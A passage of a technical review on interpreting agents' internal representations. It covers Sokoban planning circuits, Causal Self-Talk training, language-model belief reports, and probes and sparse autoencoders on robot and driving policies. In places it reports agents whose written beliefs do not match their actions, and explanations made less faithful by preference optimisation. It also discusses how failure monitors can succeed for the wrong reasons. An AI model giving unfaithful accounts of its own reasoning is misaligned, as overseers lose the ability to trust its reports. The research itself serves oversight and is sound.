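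The researchers tested several of these parts by interfering with them. For the fourth, they looked at cases where a planned square lost most of its activation just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as the competition in the fifth part. When they removed the weights behind that competition in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

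The second part implies that the agent's extension kernels, which it learned on small boards, may be too weak to keep a long path active on large ones. The researchers had replaced the agent's final layers with a simpler readout that works on boards of any size. The modified agent solved zigzag mazes up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain its memory by 1.2, it solved mazes up to 25 by 25.

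Four more agents trained from different random starting weights had similar path channels and extension kernels. The researchers still can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes makes it choose a different plan. They studied only DRC agents in Sokoban, and a network without such a convenient layout might plan differently.

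### Does the agent search among plans?

Bush and colleagues concluded that their agent searches in both directions and evaluates what it finds. Taufeeque and colleagues agreed that their agent has a plan, but doubted that it searches. They define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. In 2024 they had seen plans replace one another, but had not found that the agent represents several plans at once or compares them. They stated this conclusion with low confidence.

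Part of the researchers' evidence was a negative result from probing. Like many agents, theirs has a second output that estimates future reward. If the agent compared plans, its memory might contain a separate estimate for each one. A probe that read the whole board predicted the agent's overall estimate almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.977 to 0.997 depending on the layer. Probes that read one square at a time reached only 0.410 to 0.792, and the researchers could see no pattern of values belonging to different plans.

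The whole-board probe probably succeeded by counting the squares on the agent's planned path, since averaging each channel over the board before probing worked almost as well. The agent loses 0.1 points for each remaining step, so the length of the path nearly determines the future reward. The one-square probes may have failed because the agent doesn't evaluate separate plans, or because it does so in a form that a linear probe of one square can't detect.

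*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* shows that, in a level with two equally good routes, the agent's path channels represent both at the same time until the slightly stronger representation suppresses the other. The agent therefore does generate competing plans and select between them, but whether it evaluates their outcomes is still disputed.

One experiment suggests that the agent evaluates plans only in a limited way. The researchers planted two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each ending two squares from the target. The agent completed both and chose the longer one, which would earn it less reward, because that route reached the target with a higher activation. When the longer route ended three squares from the target and the shorter one ended two squares away, the agent chose the shorter one. So the agent rejects routes that run into walls,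 but it doesn't compare the total lengths of routes that work.

Taufeeque and colleagues now compare the activations to a value function and describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained network that pursues a goal through reasoning of its own. Whether that description is justified depends on how much evaluation one requires of a mesa-optimizer. The mechanism is more useful than the label for explaining a single move. The planted routes show that the agent takes the route whose activation wins the competition, and that length matters only because shorter routes tend to connect sooner. The explanation "it took this route because it was shorter" would therefore usually match what the agent does, but give the wrong reason.

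## Training an agent to act on its own decoded beliefs

To steer the Sokoban agent, researchers had to find the right direction in its memory and the right strength for each edit. Roy and colleagues had tried another approach in 2022, which they called Causal Self-Talk (CST). They gave an agent a readable report of its own beliefs as an input and trained it to depend on that report, so that a person could redirect the agent by changing a few words in the report.

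An ordinary decoder's report is not an input to the agent, so editing the report can't change any later action. Training the agent to act on its decoded beliefs is meant to address this problem.

### Why feeding the report back is not enough

The obvious fix is to make the report zₜ part of the agent's next input, alongside the new observation and the old memory hₜ:

hₜ₊₁ = f(oₜ₊₁, zₜ, hₜ)

Roy and colleagues call this a re-routed decoder. An edit to the report can now affect later actions, but nothing in training ensures that it will. The function f receives the old memory as well as the report, and the decoder produced the report from that same memory. For any fact s about the environment,

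I(s; zₜ | hₜ, oₜ₊₁) = 0

so the report tells the agent nothing that it couldn't get from its memory and the next observation. It is also a noisier source than the memory, because it is a single random draw from the decoder's probabilities. Reinforcement learning has little reason to give the report any weight, and if the agent ignores it, editing it does nothing.

Roy and colleagues compare the arrangement to a conversation in which the speaker and listener know exactly the same things. They had to give the listener less information to make the report worth using.

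### Resetting the memory

They did this by replacing the agent's memory with an older one from the same episode:

1. At step t, the decoder produces the report zₜ from the current memory hₜ.
2. The training program discards hₜ and restores the memory from an earlier step, hₖ.
3. The agent combines the old memory with the current report and the next observation: h′ₜ₊₁ = f(oₜ₊₁, zₜ, hₖ).
4. Training adjusts the agent so that it can carry on from h′ₜ₊₁.

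Suppose the agent found a certain object in the red room at step 150, and at step 200 the program resets the agent's memory to what it was at step 0. The agent no longer remembers the object. Unless the next observation shows the object, the agent can avoid searching again only by using the report, so training now favours using it.

In principle, one recorded episode provides many such exercises, because any earlier memory can replace any later one. An episode of 5,000 steps contains about 12.5 million pairs of k and t.

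### Three definitions of a successful recovery

Roy and colleagues tried three training targets for the agent after a reset.

CST-RL uses the ordinary reward. The resets happen during play, and the agent then has to collect as much reward as it can with the restored memory. This needs no extra loss term but requires extra play, because the agent has to keep playing after each reset.

CST-MR (memory reconstruction) trains the agent to restore the memory it would have had without the reset. It adds the loss

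L_MR = ‖h′ₜ₊₁ − hₜ₊₁‖²

CST-PD (policy distillation) trains the agent to behave as it would have behaved without the reset:

L_PD = Σ γ(d) · KL(πₜ₊d ‖ π′ₜ₊d), summed over d > 0

Here πₜ₊d is the agent's action probabilities d steps later with its memory intact, and π′ₜ₊d is the corresponding probabilities after the reset. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The function γ sets how much each later step counts. Both CST-MR and CST-PD can train on recorded play, with simulated resets.

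Memory reconstruction is the most demanding target. The agent in the experiment had a recurrent memory with 512 units, while its more detailed report only named one of four rooms for each of four objects. That allows 4⁴ = 256 reports, far too few to specify 512 continuous numbers, so the loss generally can't reach zero. Policy distillation is less demanding because the agent has to recover only what affects its actions.

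### A search for named ducks

The test environment, DaxDucks, was a simulated 3D building with a central room and four outer rooms, each with walls of a different colour. Each outer room contained a duck. The four ducks looked the same but had different tags ("dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" and "plork"). To read a tag, the agent had to enter the room and look straight at the duck. Its observation then included a line such as "This is a kleeg."

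Each trial began in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai." The trial ended when the agent touched any duck, and the agent earned a reward if it touched the right one. The ducks usually kept their tags for the next trial, but there was a 10% chance that the environment shuffled the tags. An episode lasted 5,000 steps, so an agent that remembered the tags could complete many more trials than one that searched each time.

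The reports came in two formats. In the one-hot format, the decoder named a room for each of the four tags. In the language format, it produced a sentence about only the requested tag, such as "The gavagai is in the red room." Roy and colleagues trained both decoders on the ducks' true locations from the simulator.

Those labels describe the environment and not the agent's beliefs, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. Suppose that the agent has just seen the gavagai in the red room and a new trial begins. If every arrangement is equally likely after a shuffle, the probability that the gavagai is still there is

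0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925

The agent can't see whether a shuffle has happened, so a well-trained decoder should give the red room a probability of 92.5%, the best estimate the memory allows. The agent may act on a different estimate, and resetting the memory is meant to make the two estimates match.

In these experiments, every reset restored the memory from the start of the episode (k = 0). For CST-RL, the program reset the memory with 3% probability at each step, or about 150 times per episode.

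### Which agents followed their reports

To measure correlational faithfulness, Roy and colleagues took moments when the agent was in the central room and recorded the probability the report gave to the requested duck being in the room the agent visited next. The duck's true location didn't matter, so an agent that wrongly believed the gavagai was in the red room, reported this and went there would score well. Even a perfect report should score below 100%, because an agent that doesn't know where the duck is has to pick some room to search first.

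To test causal faithfulness, they began each trial by inserting a report that the requested duck was in a randomly chosen outer room, then measured how often the agent went to that room next. By chance, the agent would do so about a quarter of the time.

With one-hot reports, CST had about the same correlational faithfulness as the ordinary and re-routed decoders, but all three versions of CST did much better on the causal test. Editing the ordinary decoder's report could have no effect, and the re-routed decoder did only very slightly better than chance, as expected from the redundancy argument.

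The language format gave weaker results. CST-RL still had a large effect and CST-PD a moderate one, but CST-MR either disrupted the agent's learning or left its behaviour unaffected by the reports. Results may differ between the formats because a one-hot report covers all four ducks, while a sentence covers only one. After a reset, an agent with a sentence about the gavagai still has to search for the other three ducks in later trials. The number of training runs per method varied from one to ten, so small differences between CST versions deserve little weight.

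The causal test has a more serious limitation. Because training always restored the memory from the start of the episode, the researchers had to reset the memory whenever they inserted a report. The test therefore shows that an agent follows the report when it has nothing else to rely on. In ordinary play, the agent has its full memory and the report is as redundant as before, so an agent could learn to use the report only after a reset. Inserting a false report while leaving the memory intact would show whether this happens.

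### Guiding the agent to reward

Most of the reports inserted in the causal test were false. Roy and colleagues also inserted true ones to find out whether a person could help the agent by telling it where to go.

The researchers shuffled the tags before every trial, which made the agent's memory of earlier trials useless. An agent that has to search is equally likely to find the right duck in the first, second, third or fourth room it visits, so it visits 2.5 rooms on average. With a correct report, it needs to visit only one. The researchers compared the agent's reward with two reference points: its reward without help when the tags changed on every trial, and its reward when the tags never changed.

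The inserted reports successfully guided agents trained with CST, and CST-RL again had the strongest effect. This is good evidence that the agent can use a report's content, since it had to act on a different location in each trial. Being able to guide the agent this way is also a practical benefit that an ordinary decoder can't offer.

### Explaining an existing agent or training an explainable one

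Apart from a few designs with built-in codes, the other auxiliary networks in this report so far were meant to explain an existing agent. CST changes the agent to make it easier to explain. A variant of the door-and-lamp example shows why this matters. Suppose the agent sees the door only at the start of an episode and has to remember whether it was open, and its reports describe only the lamp. The original agent ignores the lamp. After a reset, though, the lamp report is the agent's best clue, because the rule "go forward when the report is 'lit'" is right in 90% of states. CST would train the agent to follow this rule. Editing the lamp report after a reset would then change the agent's action every time, so the lamp would pass the causal test, but that result would be true only of the new agent.

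Roy and colleagues accept that CST interferes with the agent more than a decoder does, but reply that the interference can be small, since researchers could fine-tune an existing agent or change only the function that updates its memory. In their experiments, all agents earned similarly high rewards. But agents can earn the same reward in different ways, as the fine-tuned Atari machines showed. The memory update is also a large part of what an explanation of an agent has to cover.

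How much this objection matters depends on why someone wants the explanation. Someone investigating an accident needs to know what the agent involved was doing, and a retrained copy could mislead them. A company deciding which agent to release can release the one trained with CST, so the reports describe the agent in use.

Another drawback of CST is that it needs labels for the beliefs it reports. A simulator can provide the location of every duck, but a robot in a real house has no such source, and labels for goals or plans would be even harder to collect. Roy and colleagues suggest training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data, but leave open how reliable the reports would be in situations where the decoder had no labels.

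Another limitation is that the agent's memory is always reset to the start of the episode, so the report has to contain everything the agent needs from the past. This is feasible with four ducks but would be hopeless for a long household task. The researchers propose restoring a more recent memory instead, so that the report only has to cover what has changed since then. This should also teach the agent to combine a report with a partly filled memory. They didn't test this more general version.

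Finally, reward can favour a useful report over a true one. If the gavagai has a 60% chance of being in a distant room and a 40% chance of being in a nearby one, checking the nearby room first may well be faster on average. For an agent with no memory that goes to whichever room is reported, the report "nearby room" would then earn more reward, although "distant room" is more likely to be true. Training the decoder on true locations counteracts this, but only where there are labels. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that CST-RL may have done well because truth and reward were closely aligned in DaxDucks. They regard CST-PD as safer in this respect, since it trains the agent to reproduce its own behaviour.

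Later research on language models gives this worry some support. *Truthful or Fabricated?* found that preference optimisation, which trains a model to give answers that a learned judge scores highly, can make the model's explanations less faithful. The judge scores both the answer and how appropriate the explanation seems, and these two criteria can conflict.

### Language models that write down their beliefs

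Later work on training agents to act on their reports has mostly used language models. A language model agent can write a sentence about the situation before it acts, and that sentence becomes part of its input. In effect, the agent has a re-routed decoder from the start. The same redundancy is present, because the agent can usually still read everything the sentence was based on.

Writing a belief down doesn't guarantee that the agent acts on it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the language model that Arghal and colleagues had studied, on the same kind of grid with a key and a locked door. They describe three cases in which the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. The model's reasoning text had much more influence on its actions. When the researchers transplanted the beginning of the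 reasoning from one decision into another, the model's action tended to follow the transplanted text. The edits they tried on its activations gave only limited control.

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, measured the problem in three models that can process images. In one task, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. Before each action, it writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent's line still named several answers, untrained agents gave a final answer 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

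### Taking the history away

One remedy is to make the reset permanent. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, have a language model write a belief at each step and then choose its action from that belief alone:

bₜ ~ P(b | bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)  and  aₜ ~ P(a | bₜ)

where ~ means that the text on the left is drawn from the probabilities on the right. The model also receives the task instructions, but it never sees the earlier observations again. Anything it learned from them can affect the action only through the written belief, so the redundancy is gone.

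The drawback is that mistakes in a belief carry forward. In number-guessing games, for example, models recorded guesses they had never made or wrongly ruled out codes with repeated characters. They could have caught such errors if they'd had the full history to check. Across five tasks, untrained models lost up to 58% of their success rate when they had to rely on their beliefs.

Training recovered much of this. In a programming task where the model questions a simulated user and then writes code, a trained model with the full history passed 51.9% of the tests. A model trained to work from beliefs passed 45.5%. This rose to 47.9% when Lidayan and colleagues also rewarded each belief for how well the model could reconstruct the latest observation from it:

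r = log P(oₜ | bₜ, aₜ, bₜ₊₁)

Unlike CST, this reward needs no labels for the true state of the environment. It does not check that every statement in the belief is true, so a belief could contain the latest observation alongside a false conclusion.

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models for the belief and the action. The belief consists of short claims, each with one of seven certainty labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". The action model receives these claims, the goal and the current observation, but not the history. Across three kinds of text adventure, the larger of the two versions tested won an average of 79.3% of games, compared with 74.0% for an agent trained to choose actions directly, so withholding the history doesn't have to reduce performance. However, the belief model's reward depends partly on whether the agent wins, which creates some of the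 same pressure towards useful claims that Roy and colleagues worried about.

When the belief is the only record of the past, the agent has to use it, but it may not interpret a claim as a person would. To check, researchers could change "the key is in the kitchen" to "the key is in the bedroom" and count how often the agent goes to the bedroom. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) includes a similar test for question answering. Its models have to answer from their written reasoning without seeing the question again. Corrupting that reasoning lowered the probability of the answer more than it did in comparable models that could still see the question. Relying on the text alone lowered accuracy by about 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

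### Rewarding the action instead of the report

Sin and colleagues let their agents keep the full history and changed the reward. During training, the simulator calculates which answers the evidence still allows and how probable each one is. An ideal player, π*, then uses these probabilities b to decide whether to answer or keep looking. The agent's reward for an action u is

R = log π*(u | b)

Suppose the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3, so the object must be under cup 2 or cup 4. Lifting another cup earns a reward of about 0, while answering "cup 4" earns −7.42, even if the object is there. Penalising even a lucky guess removes one way for reward to favour a report made without evidence.

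The reward does not depend on the written line. Even so, when the evidence was insufficient and their line named several possibilities, the trained agents answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of turns. Sin and colleagues also tried rewarding the line for its accuracy. The table gives the percentage of episodes solved by one model, which trained on HiddenGames and had not seen the other two sets of tasks.

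| What the reward covered | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
| Action only | 35.3 | 23.9 | 55.5 |
| Action and line | 35.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 |
| Line only | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |

Rewarding only the line did not improve the agent's performance on the training tasks and made it worse on the others. As with the re-routed decoder, training the report doesn't by itself teach the agent to act on it.

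The low rate of premature answers is a result about correlational faithfulness. There is some evidence that the agents' decisions follow the line even when it is wrong. On the tabletop tasks, which include the cups, trained agents whose line named a single answer then answered in 78.6% of turns when the evidence was sufficient and 78.5% when it wasn't. But the agents reason before they write the line, and a misreading at that stage could produce both the line and the action. Changing "cups 2, 4" to "cup 4" just before the agent acts, while leaving the reasoning and history unchanged, would test whether the line itself influences the action.

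This method depends even more on a simulator than CST does, because it needs the exact probability of every possible answer. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) may offer a way to avoid needing labels. In a controlled experiment, language models trained only to make decisions also learned to report their own preferences faithfully. In the faithful models, the preferences and the apparent reporting mechanism were in the same parts of the network. The experiment covered only simple linear preferences in one family of models. The paper's method can distinguish groups of faithful and unfaithful models, but it can't yet certify that an individual model is faithful.

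## Probes and sparse autoencoders on robot and driving policies

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs movements for a robot. Most such policies start as networks trained on images and text, which researchers then train further on recordings of robots at work. Two of them, OpenVLA and π0.5, appear in most of the experiments below.

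OpenVLA has seven billion parameters and outputs each movement as seven tokens, the way a language model outputs words. Each token selects one of 256 levels for one part of the movement, such as how far to move left or right. In π0.5, a backbone of about two billion parameters processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, produces a chunk of upcoming movements as continuous numbers. The action expert starts from random numbers and corrects them over several steps, a technique called flow matching.

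| Policy | Task | Training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Robot arm | Imitation |
| π0.5 | Robot arm | Imitation |
| LingBot-VLA | Two robot arms | Imitation |
| Behaviour-cloning driver | Car in a simulator | Imitation |
| SMART | Predicting the paths of vehicles | Imitation |
| PPO driver | Car in a simulator | Reinforcement learning |

Only the last of these is a reinforcement learning agent. The methods carry over to such agents because they require only a network's activations and a way to run it, but the findings may not carry over. A policy trained by imitation has no estimate of future reward to study, and its demonstrations contain few failures. A reinforcement learning agent has practised in the situations its own mistakes lead to, so its activations during a failure may look quite different.

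### Choosing features by the robot's motion

A sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of features, and testing one of them takes many complete attempts at a task. Researchers therefore need a shortlist. They could pick features with interesting activity and watch the videos to see what was happening, but it is easy to find a story for almost any feature that way. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, chose the moments first and the features afterwards:

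1. They recorded 50 attempts at each task in LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. These keep only the strongest entries of the code, on average 64 per token.
2. They traced the path of the robot's gripper and found the fewest points that reproduce it when joined by straight lines, within a fixed error. These points, or keyframes, tend to fall where the movement changes. There were about four to seven per attempt.
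3. They grouped the keyframes of each task by camera image, robot state and the time elapsed in the attempt. Groups that occurred in at least half of the attempts counted as events, such as a grasp or a release.
4. They scored every feature by how sharply its activity changed around the events.

For a keyframe at step t, the score is

s = max(0, Σ q(δ) · z(t + δ)), summed over δ from −5 to 5

where z is the feature's activity and q is a template for a short pulse, a step up or a step down. Each template sums to zero and has length 1. With only one time step on either side, the template for a step up would be (−0.82, 0.41, 0.41). A feature with activity 0, 1, 1 would score 0.82, while one with a constant activity of 5 would score 0. The score therefore rewards change at the right moment, however active the feature is otherwise.

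The keyframes depend only on motion, so the features do not influence which moments are selected. However, the method misses events that do not change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping.

### Running the robot on rebuilt activations

Before testing any features, Jin and colleagues checked whether the autoencoders had kept the information the policy needs. They replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions throughout each attempt and counted how often the robot still completed the task. Koul and colleagues had similarly inserted their codes into Atari agents.

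| Policy and layer | Variance rebuilt | Original success | Success on rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

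The autoencoder for OpenVLA's layer 16 reproduced 99.9% of the variation in the activations, but the robot never succeeded when the policy used the reconstructed activations. Jin and colleagues attribute this to OpenVLA's use of 256 levels for movements, since a small error can shift a movement to another level and the shifts add up. In most failed attempts, the movements shrank to almost nothing. The camera image then stopped changing, so the policy had no new input to get the robot moving again.

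They used layer 31 for OpenVLA from then on, although the rebuilt activations cost half of the successes even there. To avoid this loss when editing, they left the original activations in place and added only the change they wanted:

h′ = h + (α − 1) · Σ zᵢdᵢ

The sum covers the features to be edited, where zᵢ is the activity of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Setting α to 0 switches a feature off, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. Everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in h.

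### Switching off one feature at a time

Jin and colleagues compared the features with the best event scores to three other groups: those most active near events, those most active over the whole task, and random ones that were active at least once. They switched off one feature at a time, for entire attempts. The table gives the average success rates for selected layers.

| Policy and layer | Original | Best event scores | Most active near events | Most active overall | Random |
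|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 action expert, 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

The random features are a weak control. Switching off a feature changes the activations in proportion to its activity, so switching off a rarely active one changes them little. The most active features are a better comparison. In OpenVLA, removing them lowered performance by only about four points, compared with 19 for the features with the best event scores, so timing does help to find features that matter. In the action expert, removing any of the three selected groups caused near-total failure. The robot evidently depends on those features, but the event scores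 were no better than activity alone at finding them.

Removing one feature barely affected the backbone, perhaps because other features carry the same information. Removing 16 random features at once from its first layer cut success on one group of tasks from 97.8% to 8.0%. The same edit at layer 16 had almost no effect.

In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues tested whether a sparse autoencoder is needed at all. They weakened one selected feature to 60% of its activity and compared this with equally large edits along other directions. In the action expert's layer 17, success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% with the feature, to 79.5% with a principal component (a direction of high variance), and to 89.0% with the best-scoring of 64 random directions. In OpenVLA, none of these milder edits had a measurable effect. The autoencoder's direction was therefore at most slightly better than the principal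 component, which comes from a much simpler method.

The features are also less specific than their events suggest. The researchers took the best feature for each of 30 events and switched it off in the task containing that event and in a different task. OpenVLA's success rate fell by 17.8 points in the original task and by 17.3 in the other. A label such as "grasping the moka pot" would be too narrow for a feature that matters equally in a task without a moka pot. Retraining the autoencoder from other random starting points recovered at most two of the top five features, although removing the new top features from the action expert did similar damage.

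### Changing how the robot moves

A robot can fail a task in many ways, so a drop in success is weak evidence of what a feature does. Jin and colleagues therefore also measured how high a robot controlled by π0.5 lifted a bowl. Amplifying one feature by half raised the lift by 6.1 cm in one task, and another feature added 7.2 cm in a second task. The robot completed every attempt. But they highlighted these two features after screening several, and the one that added 6.1 cm came from the random group.

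A follow-up with different features and new starting positions gave a more modest result. Amplifying one feature by half raised a bowl by 0.9 cm, and doubling it raised the bowl by only 0.6 cm. Switching the feature off made all 30 attempts fail. A second feature raised a milk carton no more than a random feature did.

The researchers also tried the method on a physical arm, using a version of π0.5 fine-tuned to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing features in the action expert's last layer moved the gripper further from the chips named in the instruction, while the results for earlier layers were noisier. However, the researchers could not reliably choose which colour the arm approached. They kept the edits small because strong ones can cause large, sudden movements near people.

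### Estimating progress through a task

Progress Probes are much simpler. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe on the activations of π0.5's backbone to predict how much of a task remains. Their labels came from successful demonstrations. At step t of a demonstration with T steps, the remaining share is 1 − t/T. During a new attempt, the monitor computes

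s = p − (1 − t/μ)

where p is the probe's estimate and μ is the average length of a successful demonstration. If s passes a threshold, the robot is behind schedule and the monitor raises an alarm.

They fine-tuned π0.5 on 5,000 simulated demonstrations, trained the probe on 300, and tested it on 600 attempts, half of them failures. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a failed attempt gets a higher score than a successful one. Guessing would give 0.5. The probe reached 0.909, compared with 0.930 for a detector trained on labelled failures and 0.922 for a fine-tuned four-billion-parameter model that judges robot videos. The probe took about 0.03 milliseconds per estimate, and the video model took 550.

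These results are correlational, and they lack an important baseline. Elapsed time is part of the score, so the monitor can work even if the probe has learned nothing. Suppose that μ is 100 and the probe always outputs 0.5. A successful attempt that ends at step 100 has a highest score of 0.5. A failed attempt that runs to a limit of 200 steps reaches

0.5 − (1 − 200/100) = 1.5

The monitor would then separate the two perfectly by length alone. Comparing it with a version that uses a constant p would show what the activations contribute.

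Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested a probe on PaliGemma, the image-and-text network that π0.5 was developed from. The probe predicted progress in successful attempts with an R² of 0.69, compared with 0.83 for π0.5, and detected failures with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for π0.5 in that experiment. Training on robot actions seems to have made progress easier to decode, but most of the signal was available without it.

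On a physical arm, with 20 attempts per task, the AUROC for individual time steps ranged from 0.92 for moving a bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average of 0.78, though their six task scores average 0.72. Spilled beans take up only a small part of the image, and the researchers suggest that the activations may hardly change during a spill.

### Failures described by named features

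A progress monitor can detect that something is wrong but not what. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from named sparse features. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true in at least 90% of the cases where the feature was active, and kept the name only if this held again in new attempts. In OpenVLA, no single neurons, random directions or features of an untrained copy qualified for a name.

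The monitor records when each named feature is active and for how long, and combines these numbers xⱼ into a weighted sum. The difference between an attempt's score and the average for successful attempts then splits exactly into one part per number:

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)

For instance, if the gripper closes before reaching the bowl, the largest parts might belong to "gripper closing next", which became active too early, and "bowl grasped", which never became active. A language model turns this record into a short note.

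On π0.5 in simulation, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.988 for one that used all the activations. It caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. Unlike Bhardwaj and colleagues, Ahmed and colleagues also tested a rule based only on time, which raised an alarm when an attempt outlasted 95% of the successful ones. That rule responded 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, depending on the tasks, compared with 10 to 28 for the named features. For LingBot-VLA, they scored only the opening frames, where an attempt's length can't help distinguish failures. The AUROC was 0.72 on one task and 0.58 on another, where most failures happened after those frames.

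Detection was much weaker on the physical robot, at 0.70 and 0.60 for two tasks, with margins of error that included chance performance. Operators had ended failing attempts after about two seconds, so the recordings contained little of each failure.

All of this is correlational, so the formula explains exactly why the alarm went off but not why the robot failed. For OpenVLA, the type of failure given in the notes was correct in only 15 of 48 cases, about as often as with a mechanical rule applied to the same record.

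### A feature that pushes the wrong way

Ahmed and colleagues intervened on the features for movement, but only in simulation. They held one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the robot acted, and counted the steps in which the arm moved in the direction the feature was named for. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of such steps from between 0% and 25% to between 92% and 100% for 12 of 14 movements, while random directions in activation space never raised it by more than eight percentage points. For these 12 movements, the names describe what the features do as well as when they are active.

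In π0.5, the same intervention had the opposite effect. The feature for movement in the +x direction was active almost only when the robot was about to move that way. Holding it at a high value reduced the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. Another feature predicted movement in the opposite direction, −x, but too poorly to be given a label. Holding it at a high value raised the share of +x steps from 36% to 100% and made every attempt fail.

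Ordinary probes trained on the labels also pointed the wrong way, so the autoencoder was not the cause. Flow matching may explain how a feature can predict a movement almost perfectly but shift it in the opposite direction when edited. The action expert repeatedly corrects a draft of the movement, so its activations have to represent the draft. A feature that tracks the draft's motion along +x will therefore predict the final movement well. But if an edit makes the draft appear to go too far along +x, the later layers may correct it in the other direction. Nobody has confirmed this explanation.

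### Predicting other cars and planning a route

The driving study includes the only policy in this section trained by reinforcement learning. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares a behaviour-cloning driver, which copies recorded human driving, with a driver trained by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It also studies SMART. The data came from about 90,000 recorded traffic scenes, and the PPO driver trained on up to 10,000 of them.

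Linear probes were trained to predict which square of an 8 by 8 grid around the car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Probes on the policies' activations did better than probes on the raw input. For the behaviour-cloning driver, this gain grew until the driver had trained on about 10,000 scenes, then levelled off. The PPO driver's gain was larger at first, but much of that lead had gone by 10,000 scenes. The PPO driver also collided much less often and eventually covered 99% of the distance to its goal on average.

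Before collisions, the probes showed that both drivers represented nearby vehicles much more strongly than usual only in the last second, which is generally too late to avoid a crash. This finding is correlational, and data for the PPO driver are sparse because it had so few collisions. When the researchers removed all the other vehicles, the drivers left the road more often, even though driving should have been easier. They apparently relied on other cars for something besides avoiding them.

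To link the predictions to the policy's own plan, Jeon and colleagues changed the predicted path of one other vehicle. As in the Sokoban experiments, they added a probe's weights to the activations, here those for that vehicle in an early layer. They then used a probe on a later layer to decode where the policy planned to drive. In some scenes the edit put the other vehicle's predicted path in the car's way, and in others it corrected a wrong prediction.

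| Policy | Scenes | Decoded plan changed |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 59 | 36 (61%) |
| PPO | 58 | 37 (64%) |
| SMART | 64 | 40 (63%) |

The effect of this intervention was measured only by another probe's output, and the car never drove along the new plan. An edit to one vehicle's activations could spread to the later layer and change what the probe decodes there without changing the steering. How much the result shows also depends on how often a random edit of the same size would change the decoded plan. The PPO driver had only five scenes with a wrong prediction to correct, so most of the support for the claim that better predictions lead to safer plans comes from the policies trained by imitation.

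### What a board game makes easier

In Sokoban, an edit either produces the intended move or doesn't, but a robot's movement can change by any amount, and a count of successes may miss the change. When Jin and colleagues switched off OpenVLA's event features, the gripper strayed from its original path by an average of 4.5 cm in attempts that succeeded both with and without the edit, compared with 1.8 cm when they switched off random features.

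An edit that shifts the arm slightly also changes what the robot sees next, which leads to new activations and another movement, so the final result mixes the feature's effect with everything that followed. Jin and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks, from starting positions where π0.5 normally succeeded. Switching off one feature for the last 30 steps reduced the success rate to 71.1%, and doing so for the whole attempt reduced it to 16.7%. Short edits show more clearly what a feature does at a particular moment, but errors can still build up over 30 steps.

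Rerunning a simulation from a saved moment can separate some of these effects. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) used this method to find each failure's point of no return, after which OpenVLA recovered in no more than 10% of repeated tries. Before that point, sparse features predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.71. An alarm set to catch 88% of failures in time also went off in 64% of successful attempts, while a stricter alarm caught 33% of failures and went off in 14% of successful attempts. The predictions may depend partly on which task was being attempted, since OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts at one task and 12% at another.

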